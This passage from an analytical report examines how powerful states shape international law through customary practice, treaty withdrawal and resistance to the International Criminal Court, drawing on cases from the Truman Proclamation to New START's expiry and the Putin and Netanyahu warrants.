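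This may also explain why the United States offered little legal argument for the raid on Caracas and much more for the war on Iran. The raid lasted less than half an hour and hardly depended on allies, while a long war in the Gulf required bases, air defences and ships from many countries. But the explanation fits poorly with the timing, because Britain had already opened its bases to American bombers, on a separate legal argument, by the time Waltz sent his letter.

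## How dominant states change customary law through their own conduct

A government's legal argument for one operation can also be an attempt to change the law for later ones. Customary law has no formal amendment procedure, so a state that wants a different rule usually has to act against the existing one and see which states object.

Suppose a dominant state starts boarding foreign ships on the high seas because it suspects them of cutting undersea cables. Current law mostly forbids this, but the state announces that every country has a right to protect its cables. Over the next ten years, 8 other countries board ships for the same reason, 12 protest, and 170 do and say nothing. If silence counts as acceptance, 178 of them have accepted the new rule; otherwise only 8 have, and the old rule survives.

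The International Law Commission says a state's silence may count as acceptance of a practice as law if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that consistently objects while a rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, can escape the rule even if it comes to bind everyone else. In 1951 the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of enclosed bays could not bind Norway, which had always opposed it.

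### Why power counts

No state has a greater formal say in making customary law, but a naval power may board ships regularly and publish its legal reasons, while a country without a navy can't board any. The American manual on the law of war runs to more than a thousand pages. A judge or scholar looking for evidence of custom will therefore find much of it in US government documents.

Powerful states can also object more easily to other states' legal claims. Since 1979 the United States has regularly sent warships through waters where it thinks the coastal state claims more rights than the law allows. A small country can only send a letter, and even that may be risky if the country depends on the other state's aid or market.

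The International Court of Justice gave powerful states a further argument in 1969, in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along lines equidistant from their coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, this would have left Germany with a small wedge. Germany had not ratified the treaty that contained the equidistance rule, so its neighbours argued that the rule had become custom. The Court disagreed, holding that a treaty rule could become custom quickly, but only if practice was extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected".

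The United States takes "specially affected" states to mean those with "a distinctive history of participation" in the matter. On the law of war, those are the states that have fought most often. Heller objects that this reading would give especially belligerent states a veto over new rules. It would also give less weight to the views of a country that has been bombed repeatedly but has never bombed anyone, though that country is surely affected too.

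### The Truman Proclamation

The clearest American success in changing customary law came on 28 September 1945, when President Harry Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the continental shelf, the fairly shallow seabed that extends from the coast. *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf* (Scharf, 2013) calls this a radical departure. Until then, a country had controlled only a narrow strip of coastal water, with the high seas beyond it.

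Mexico made a similar claim a month later. Six states had followed within about three years, according to Young's *Recent Developments with Respect to the Continental Shelf*. By 1950 a committee of international lawyers in London regarded coastal states' control of the shelf as customary law. The American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) reported that the committee knew of no government protest against the claims it cited. The British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht that year called this virtually "instant custom". Governments put the principle into a 1958 treaty that took effect in 1964.

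Truman's claim spread quickly because almost every coastal state could gain from copying it. A government could claim its own continental shelf by decree, whereas protesting would have weakened its own future claim. Hardly anyone was yet drilling far from shore, so few states had to give anything up. American officials explained in a statement (Truman Library, 1945) that wartime advances had brought the minerals within reach and that ships could still sail freely above them.

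American power probably helped the US claim to its offshore seabed become law, but other coastal states had so much to gain from making the same claim that it is hard to say how much that power mattered. The United States also couldn't control how other states extended the idea. Chile and Peru soon claimed the waters above the seabed as well, out to 200 nautical miles. The United States protested in 1948, and over the following decades Peru and Ecuador seized many American tuna boats. In 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states control of fishing out to 200 miles. The United States proclaimed a 200-mile zone of its own the next year.

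### Force against a state that is "unwilling or unable"

On the traditional view, a state may use force in self-defence on another state's territory only if the other state is responsible for the attack. The United States and some of its allies argue that a state that has been attacked may also strike an armed group in a country that hasn't consented, if that country's government is unwilling or unable to stop the group.

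The usual precedent for the "unwilling or unable" doctrine dates from 1837, when British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that rebels were using to cross into Canada. The doctrine was thus first used against the United States. The Lieber Institute's *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable*, published in 2024, lists nine uses of some version of it between then and 2011.

In September 2014 the United States invoked the "unwilling or unable" doctrine before the Security Council to justify bombing the Islamic State (IS) in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Canada and Australia later sent letters with similar wording. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that Syria had lost effective control of the territory IS held, and they also relied on a Council resolution that had recognised IS's control.

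Researchers have tried to count how many states accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Elena Chachko and Deeks published a survey in 2016, *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, and Brunnée and Toope re-examined its evidence in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2018). Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) sorted the statements governments made at an informal Security Council meeting that Mexico convened.

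| Study | In favour | Against | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chachko and Deeks | 13, three of them only implicitly | 4 | 9 ambiguous |
| Brunnée and Toope | 5, one of them ambiguously | 120 states wanted self-defence kept narrow | Most silent on the strikes in Syria |
| Just Security | 9 | 4 | 8 intermediate or ambiguous, 13 with no clear position |
| Lieber Institute | About 13 | Brazil and Mexico, among others | Most silent |

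The studies measure slightly different things. The nine states in the 2021 study claimed a broad right to strike armed groups abroad, but not all used the words "unwilling or unable". The 120 states belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, which declared in 2016 that Article 51 "should not be re-written or re-interpreted" but did not mention the doctrine by name. Even the highest count of supporting states is about 7 per cent of the UN's members, far short of general practice.

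Britain shows how hard it is to classify states' positions on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Prime Minister David Cameron twice invoked the doctrine in public in November 2015, but his government's letters to the Security Council never did. In January 2017 the British attorney general said that "a number of states" had confirmed the doctrine, and cited a survey by Chachko and Deeks that had counted Britain among those states.

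Academic support has been circular too. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015) criticises an article that cited only Deeks's essay *Unwilling or Unable* (2012) for the claim that state practice had established the doctrine. Deeks, however, had found no case in which states clearly said they followed the doctrine because the law required it.

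In a position paper, Mexico's government explained why so many states say nothing when others invoke Article 51 (Mexico 2025). It counted at least 78 invocations since 2021. The Security Council doesn't send reports of these invocations to every UN member, and small delegations don't have time to find them. The Council left ten reports undiscussed in 2020 and seven in 2021. Mexico wanted a UN committee to debate the issue, but the committee works by consensus, and a minority of states, all of which had invoked the doctrine, blocked the proposal. Under the International Law Commission's test, a government's silence doesn't count as acceptance of a claim it never saw.

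Doubts about the doctrine did affect the war in Syria. Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands at first limited their part in the campaign to Iraq, which had consented, and justified operations in Syria only after the Council's resolution of November 2015. Domestic politics may also explain their caution. By then the United States had been bombing Syria without them for more than a year. It still had about 900 soldiers there in November 2023, and its published position allows it to stay until hostilities end, even if the local government becomes able to deal with the group. The Lieber Institute found that five of the six earlier cases involving other states suggested that the right to stay ends sooner.

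How governments react also depends on which country is bombed. In September 2025 Israel struck Hamas leaders in Qatar, which was mediating in the Gaza war and hosts a large American base. The Security Council's members, including the United States, condemned the strike but did not name Israel. Opinio Juris' *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (2026) uses the case to examine how contested claims of self-defence work against weaker and mediating states. Syria's only comparable support on the Council came from Russia and, at times, China.

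### Taking the law of the sea without the treaty

The United States has never joined the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has 169 parties by Heller's count. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation, which the United States regards as customary law. He rejected the rules on deep-sea mining.

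The United States has benefited considerably from treating parts of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as customary law without joining the convention. In December 2023 it announced the outer limits of its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, using the convention's modern definition of the shelf, as the State Department lawyer Baumert (2024) describes in *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles*. The area covers about a million square kilometres. A member of the convention would generally have to share some of the revenue from minerals extracted there, but the United States has not accepted that duty. Russia and China objected that it was picking the parts of the treaty it liked.

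The American answer is legally defensible, because one article of a treaty can become custom without the rest. In the North Sea cases, the Court treated the basic right to a continental shelf as custom but the equidistance rule as binding only under the treaty.

Mining is a harder test of this position. The convention calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind" and lets companies mine it only under contract with the International Seabed Authority. A 1980 American statute treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that statute, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. China said the order violated international law. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, finished a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial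 mining together.

The United States can argue that the mining rules bind only the convention's members or, if the rules have become custom, that it has persistently objected to them. But its record is less consistent than that second argument suggests. In 1970 it voted for a General Assembly declaration, adopted by 108 votes to none, that no state should claim seabed rights incompatible with a future international regime. Congress also described the 1980 statute as an interim measure until a treaty took effect.

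Custom could still matter commercially. The convention forbids its members to recognise mining rights that anyone acquires outside its system. The Metals Company has relied on a Swiss-based partner for its mining ship and has tested smelting in Japan. Both countries are members of the convention, and an American permit can't oblige either to cooperate.

The United States has navigation rights at stake as well as minerals. Its navy relies on the right of transit through international straits in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a right the United States says is customary law. Iran, which signed the convention but never ratified it, has argued since 1982 that only the treaty's members can claim that right in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's argument sounds a little more reasonable each time the United States treats part of the convention as a bargain that doesn't bind non-members.

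### Whether breaking a rule kills it

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reasoned that when a state appears to break a customary rule but defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception actually justifies the conduct.

The American law professor Thomas Franck had taken the opposite view in his 1970 article *Who Killed Article 2(4)?*, arguing that 25 years of practice had killed the Charter's ban on force. States fought through rebels and proxies, nuclear weapons made it dangerous to wait for an attack, and both superpowers claimed a right to intervene in their own regions. Henkin replied the following year that reports of the ban's death were exaggerated, because governments still accepted the rule and wars between states had become less common.

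The Court gave most weight to what governments say, while Franck gave most weight to what they do. A state that breaks a rule but claims its conduct was lawful has accepted that the rule exists. But if states break the rule often and all give the same excuse, other states will stop relying on it, even though it is still law.

That loss of confidence may also spread to other rules. *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* proposes a "broken windows" theory, in which widespread violations of some international rules make others harder to enforce. The article concerns human rights and recommends concentrating on rules that protect peace, so it offers little support for giving up the ban on force. But it does suggest that keeping a rule formally in force after states have stopped obeying it can weaken other rules.

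By the Court's reasoning, the 2026 war on Iran confirmed the ban on force, because the United States claimed self-defence. The raid on Caracas fits that reasoning less well, since the Charter contains no exception for law enforcement. For Franck, both operations would count against the rule, as would the reluctance of America's allies to condemn them. Just Security called the strikes on Iran an unequivocal violation and asked whether they were a tipping point for the Charter.

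The allies knew about both operations and have plenty of lawyers, so they can't cite Mexico's difficulties to excuse their silence. But many kept quiet out of fear, and silence of that kind is poor evidence of what a government believes the law is. Several also defended existing borders when Greenland was at stake. The United States would also struggle to rely on their silence under its own standard. According to Heller, it holds that silence counts only when the conduct called for a response, normally because it significantly harmed the silent state. Maduro's capture did not significantly harm Germany, for example.

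The allies who stayed silent did not endorse any new rule either, such as a right for a state to seize a foreign leader whom its own courts have charged. The ban on force has therefore probably lost some credibility but remained law. Franck's argument would become much stronger if Russia or China seized a neighbour's president on criminal charges and cited Caracas as a precedent, and other states again stayed silent.

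## Withdrawal from treaties by great powers

Most modern treaties, unlike customary international law, have an exit clause, so a dominant state can often leave one lawfully by giving written notice and waiting for the notice period to end.

### The law of leaving

The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. A state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Exit clauses usually require notice, often six months or a year, but no reasons. Leaving ends only future obligations. Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom* that the state remains responsible for breaches it committed before its exit took effect. It also remains bound by any treaty duty that is part of customary law, so a state that left the Geneva Conventions still could not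 lawfully kill its prisoners of war.

Arms control treaties usually set a condition for withdrawal. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The departing state had to tell the other side what those events were, but it alone judged whether the condition was met, so the clause could not prevent it from leaving.

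A few treaties, including the UN Charter, have no exit clause. For these treaties, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that may leave must give at least twelve months' notice.

A state can also leave a treaty because another party has materially breached it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can end it only by unanimous agreement, but a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offending state.

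Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state can't use the rule to escape a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* says that states may invoke the rule only in exceptional cases. In the 1990s, Hungary argued that the end of communism and new environmental knowledge had released it from a treaty to build dams on the Danube, but the International Court of Justice rejected the argument.

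### How often states leave, and what happens to the rest

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. But states had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945. Many withdrawals were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention after joining its replacement. Helfer's data could not show whether powerful states leave more often than others.

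An easy exit makes governments more willing to join a treaty and to promise more in it. It also gives them less reason to spend money on complying, because their partners may soon leave. Helfer therefore thought negotiators should make leaving possible but not very easy.

The consequences of withdrawal depend largely on whether the remaining states can withhold the treaty's benefits from the state that leaves. Suppose ten countries each spend 4 on cutting emissions, and each country's cuts are worth 1 to every country. Each gains 10 − 4, or 6. If one leaves and stops cutting, it gains 9 and the others gain 5 each. In a trade agreement with the same numbers, the other nine could deny the leaver their low tariffs, and it would gain nothing.

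A state can also threaten to leave a treaty to win better terms. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would quit the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed to passengers injured or killed in crashes. It obtained higher limits and then cancelled the notice before it took effect. Helfer expected powerful states to succeed with this tactic more often, because their departure does more damage.

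### The American and Russian record

| State | Agreement | How it left | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ABM Treaty | Notice in December 2001, out in June 2002 | Never returned |
| United States | INF Treaty, banning ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Notice in February 2019, out in August | Both sides deployed missiles of the banned kind |
| United States | Open Skies Treaty, on unarmed observation flights | Notice in May 2020, out in November | Russia left in December 2021 |
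| United States | Paris Agreement on climate change | Out in November 2020 and again in January 2026 | Returned in February 2021, now outside |
| United States | World Health Organization (WHO) | Notice in 2020, cancelled in 2021; new notice in January 2025, out a year later | Now outside |
| United States | 66 international bodies | Presidential order in January 2026 | Depends on each body's rules |
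| Russia | Council of Europe | Notice on 15 March 2022; the Council expelled it the next day | Now outside |
| Russia | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Cancelled its ratification in November 2023 | Still a signatory |
| Russia | New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | Suspended it in February 2023; it expired in February 2026 | No successor |

The United States mostly withdrew from treaties by following their exit clauses. When it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, it also relied on the law of material breach, because it had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned missile. Its exit from the Open Skies Treaty hurt allies who had opposed the withdrawal. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share their photographs with the United States, did not get the assurance it wanted, and left as well, so European governments lost their flights over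 Russia.

None of the three Russian cases is a normal withdrawal. Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe when it was already likely to be expelled. The test-ban treaty has never taken effect. Russia cancelled its ratification but remains a signatory, like the United States, which signed in 1996 but never ratified.

The order of January 2026 covers 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Many of them are not treaties. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United States can leave by no longer taking part. It also lists the UN climate convention, a treaty that requires a year's notice, so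 the United States could not leave it before January 2027. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) found the order's practical effect hard to measure, since the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies. The climate convention may matter most, because only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement.

### What leaving the ABM Treaty cost

President George W. Bush said that the ABM Treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Putin called the U.S. withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the ABM Treaty had ended, the two presidents signed a new treaty that cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200.

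Russia retaliated the day after the ABM Treaty ended, declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never taken effect, so the United States lost a prospective benefit. The later consequences are harder to judge. In March 2018, Putin blamed the American withdrawal when he presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, though work on some of the technology had begun in Soviet times. By then the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. The United States has never tried to revive the ABM Treaty.

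Using data on all treaties registered with the UN, Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a treaty damages relations with its other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. Russia did not follow this pattern, since it was willing to sign a new arms treaty within six months of the American notice of withdrawal. But Russia was weak in 2002 and could not afford to keep all its old missiles, so it wanted lower limits whether or not it trusted American promises.

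### What leaving the WHO cost

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year. Trump gave notice in 2020, and President Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and a year later the United States left with about $260 million unpaid.

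Helfer notes that an exit has no legal effect if the state has not met the conditions for leaving. The WHO could therefore argue that the United States is still a member and owes it money. There is a precedent from around 1950, when the Soviet Union and eight allies walked out of the WHO. They came back within a few years, accepted the organisation's view that they had only stopped participating, and paid part of their missed dues.

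The WHO suffered most, cutting its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and dismissing many of its staff. The United States saved its contributions but lost its vote on health rules and on the choice of the next director-general in 2027. China's influence could grow as a result, even though the extra $500 million it promised over five years replaces only a small part of what the United States used to give.

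### What followed the end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it had to end in February 2026 unless they negotiated another. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, stopping inspections and data exchanges. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* says that Russia still kept to the main limits voluntarily and that the United States announced it was ready to do the same.

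In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump wanted a new treaty instead. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. The expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

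Neither side immediately rushed to build. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* thought each side could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years. According to Mamrov's report for Russian state media, *Гатилов* (2026), the Russian envoy Gennady Gatilov acknowledged in July that the United States was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads. But he claimed that Washington had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

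In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the US and Russian governments were not discussing a replacement. The following month, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept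 a cap, since according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

### Whether giving notice shows that a treaty binds

Some lawyers think a state shows respect for the law when it withdraws from a treaty under the treaty's own terms, because it meets its obligations until the withdrawal takes effect. A sceptic would answer that a treaty hardly binds a state that can leave at will. One way to test these views is to ask whether the state gave up anything it wanted while it waited to leave.

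The ABM Treaty appears to have delayed a missile defense project that the United States, the strongest state in the world, badly wanted, although it could not stop it. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had put off several tests that might have violated the treaty. The announcement also supported his argument that the treaty was in the way. Builders broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended.

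The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement supports the sceptical view that international law does little to constrain dominant powers. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, but under the agreement's rules the country formally remained a party until 4 November 2020. The delay barely constrained him, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

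A notice period can protect a treaty from a government near the end of its term, but it does little against a new one. The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, and the United States rejoined 107 days later. Biden was also able to cancel Trump's first notice of withdrawal from the WHO because the one-year notice period had not ended. In 2025 Trump gave notice of both withdrawals within about a week of taking office, and both took effect with three years of his term left.

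New START fits neither view well. Russia could have left on three months' notice, but instead it broke the rules on inspection and kept the limits on warheads. It then said it would keep those limits even after the treaty had ended. If so, fear of an American build-up probably explains Russia's restraint better than legal duty does. But fear could not replace the treaty's inspections, which had let each side check up to eighteen times a year whether the other was telling the truth.

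A state that wants to escape a treaty can also stay in and cheat. Suppose a dominant state gets a benefit of 3 a year from an arms treaty and would get 4 without it. If it must give six months' notice to leave, it loses 0.5 by waiting, so it will prefer giving notice to an open breach if the penalty for the breach is more than 0.5. But if it can cheat secretly, it may get 5 a year, because its partner is still complying. Russia was in roughly this position under the INF Treaty. By the American account, it tested and deployed a banned missile while the United States remained bound for at least five years after discovering the tests. Silos in Alaska are hard to hide, so a state that wants to build them has more reason to leave openly.

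Leaving a treaty also has a legal advantage over breaching it, because the other members can't use the treaty's own sanctions or tribunal against the state for what it does afterwards. They can still punish it by other means, though Helfer, like Thompson, expected mainly powerful states to do so. Helfer also thought a rare and well-explained exit would do little harm to a state's reputation, while a long series of exits could do as much harm as repeated violations. An order to leave 66 bodies at once is a fairly clear example of such a series.

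### Who can withdraw the United States

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before a president can make a treaty, but it has no rule on ending one. When President Jimmy Carter gave notice in 1978 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty on his own. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, and a fifth thought the case was premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president.

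Presidents have since ended many treaties alone. According to Helfer, the conventional view is that they may do so if the withdrawal is valid under international law. Congress has tried to limit this power. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice under the Open Skies Treaty. The first Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and the Office of Legal Counsel later declared the requirement unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. No court has ruled on that law, and a president could greatly harm NATO without formally leaving it.

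Rejoining a treaty may be harder than leaving it. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and Joe Biden rejoined it the same way. The Senate did approve the UN climate convention in 1992. Some scholars think that this consent still stands and that a later president could rely on it to rejoin the convention. If they are wrong, that president might need 67 votes in a full Senate to reverse the withdrawal that Trump ordered on his own.

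## Criminal accountability for leaders of powerful states

A state that leaves a treaty, or never joins it, mostly escapes its duties, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can prosecute officials even if their governments have rejected the court. The ICC opened in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute and tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has 125 member states, including Britain and France but not the United States, Russia or China.

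The threat of prosecution could deter even the short-sighted leaders Brewster described, who expect to leave office before a breach does their country much harm. The Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting its crimes, so a warrant would remain in force after such a leader left office. But the ICC has no police and can't hold a trial unless a state arrests the suspect.

### Which suspects the ICC can reach

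The ICC can try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide if the suspect is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction over particular events, as Ukraine did in 2014 and 2015, about ten years before it joined.

The Security Council can refer situations in any country to the ICC, as it did for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Both resolutions exempted personnel from other non-member states who took part in operations there. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria that the other thirteen members supported.

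The ICC has much narrower jurisdiction over aggression, which means planning or waging a war that manifestly violates the UN Charter. It can't try a non-member's citizens for this crime, even if they attack a member, unless the Security Council refers the situation.

| Operation | Could the ICC try war crimes? | Could it try aggression? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Yes, because Ukraine accepted its jurisdiction | No, because Russia is not a member |
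| American raid on Caracas | Yes, because Venezuela was a member | No, because the United States is not a member |
| American bombing of Iran | No, because neither state is a member | No, for the same reason |
| British operations in Iraq from 2003 | Yes, because Britain is a member | No, because this jurisdiction began only in 2018 |

The ICC must also leave a case to national authorities if they are genuinely dealing with it. In 2020 its prosecutor found reason to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes in Iraq, but closed the inquiry because she could not conclude that Britain was shielding them. The EU cited this principle in October 2026 when it tried to reassure the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026).

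The United States objects that it never consented to the ICC's authority. The lawyer Marc Weller, in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), accepts that this objection rests on an old principle that no international tribunal can judge a state without its consent. But the ICC tries individuals, and if an American murders someone in Kenya, Kenya can try him without US consent. Weller argues that states can also jointly give an international court their existing power to try foreigners for atrocities.

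The American objection still has some merit. A court that tried a general for bombing a city would in effect be judging the government that ordered the bombing, while a Kenyan murder trial would not involve judging American policy.

### Whether a sitting leader is immune

Holding office gives no one immunity under the Rome Statute. Members have accepted this for their own leaders, but a non-member's president can argue that his country never gave up his immunity under customary law. Article 98 partly supports this argument because it bars the ICC from asking a state to violate its duty to respect another country's immunity.

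In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister was immune from prosecution in other countries' courts, but that some international courts could try such a person. The ICC's appeals judges went further in 2019, in a case about Jordan's failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. They held that heads of state have no immunity under customary international law before an international court, or from arrest by a state acting on such a court's behalf.

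Critics reply that if neither Jordan nor Kenya could arrest a foreign president on its own authority, the two can't acquire that power by signing a treaty with each other. Pooling their power to try foreigners for atrocities doesn't solve this problem, because that power does not ordinarily extend to sitting presidents. The dispute matters most to a small country that a powerful suspect wants to visit. Its government may fear the suspect's country far more than it fears the ICC, and the critics' argument gives it a respectable legal reason to let the suspect leave.

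### Where Putin has travelled

On 17 March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. It was the ICC's first warrant for the leader of a permanent member of the Security Council.

South Africa, an ICC member, was due to host a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies that August. It had let al-Bashir leave in 2015, which its own courts later ruled illegal. An opposition party sued for an order to arrest Putin. President Cyril Ramaphosa told the court that Russia would regard an arrest as a declaration of war. In July, South Africa announced that Putin would not attend, and he spoke to the summit by video.

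Putin also stayed away from two summits in Brazil, another ICC member. In June 2025 his aide Yuri Ushakov gave the warrant as a reason for missing the second. But the warrant can't explain all his absences. He skipped the G20 summit in Indonesia four months before the warrant was issued and the one in India six months after, and neither country is an ICC member.

Putin has travelled freely to many other countries that are not members of the International Criminal Court, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, North Korea and India. In August 2025, Trump received him in Alaska with a red carpet.

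In September 2024 Putin made an official visit to Mongolia, an ICC member that buys nearly all its fuel from Russia. Mongolia gave him a guard of honour. The following month, ICC judges rejected Mongolia's argument that he was immune, found that it had broken its duty to arrest him and reported it to the court's assembly of member states. The Rome Statute provides no fines for such cases, and the assembly imposed no penalty. A year later Putin visited Tajikistan, also a member, which did not arrest him either.

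A warrant can keep a leader at home even if nobody expects an arrest. Suppose a summit is worth 5 to a president and arrest would harm him by 10,000. He should stay away if the chance of arrest is greater than 1 in 2,000. Putin could be almost certain of leaving Mongolia freely, but in South Africa he would have had to rely on every judge and police officer not to enforce the warrant. It gives him little reason to stop the war, because he is safe in Moscow and peace would not cancel the warrant. Ukraine has identified more than 19,000 deported children, and Russia has returned only a small minority of them.

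### The warrant for Netanyahu

In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for alleged crimes that include using starvation as a method of warfare in Gaza. Israel is not a member, but the judges relied on Palestine's membership, which began in 2015. The legal basis was much the same as in the case of Putin, who also leads a non-member and is accused of crimes on territory where the ICC has jurisdiction. The main difference is that many states dispute whether Palestine is a state that could join.

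Governments reacted very differently to the ICC's warrants for Putin and Netanyahu. President Joe Biden called the Putin warrant justified, and his administration shared evidence of Russian crimes with the court. He called the Netanyahu warrant "outrageous". France suggested that Netanyahu might be immune because Israel had not joined the ICC, but it had made no such argument for Putin. The United States can hardly maintain that the court never has authority over citizens of non-member states after helping it investigate Russians.

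Hungary, then led by his ally Viktor Orbán, received Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced that it would leave the ICC. The court's judges found in July that Hungary had broken its duty to arrest him. He has visited the United States repeatedly, and his aircraft has sometimes taken longer routes that avoided the airspace of several European ICC members. As with Putin, the warrant has restricted where he can go, and there is little evidence that it changed how his army fought.

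### A tribunal for the crime of aggression

On 25 June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, agreed to set up a special tribunal to try Russians for starting the war in Ukraine, which the ICC can't do. The tribunal relies on Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its territory, which Ukraine delegates to it by treaty. It therefore doesn't need the approval of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

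Immunity still limits the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. Its prosecutor may prepare an indictment of Russia's president, prime minister or foreign minister, but the case must then wait until the accused leaves office or Russia waives his immunity. The tribunal can try other suspects, such as generals, in their absence, so they could be tried before the president who ordered the invasion. The tribunal's founders left its funding and management to a further agreement among participating states, and no trial had begun by December 2026.

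### American opposition before the sanctions on the ICC itself

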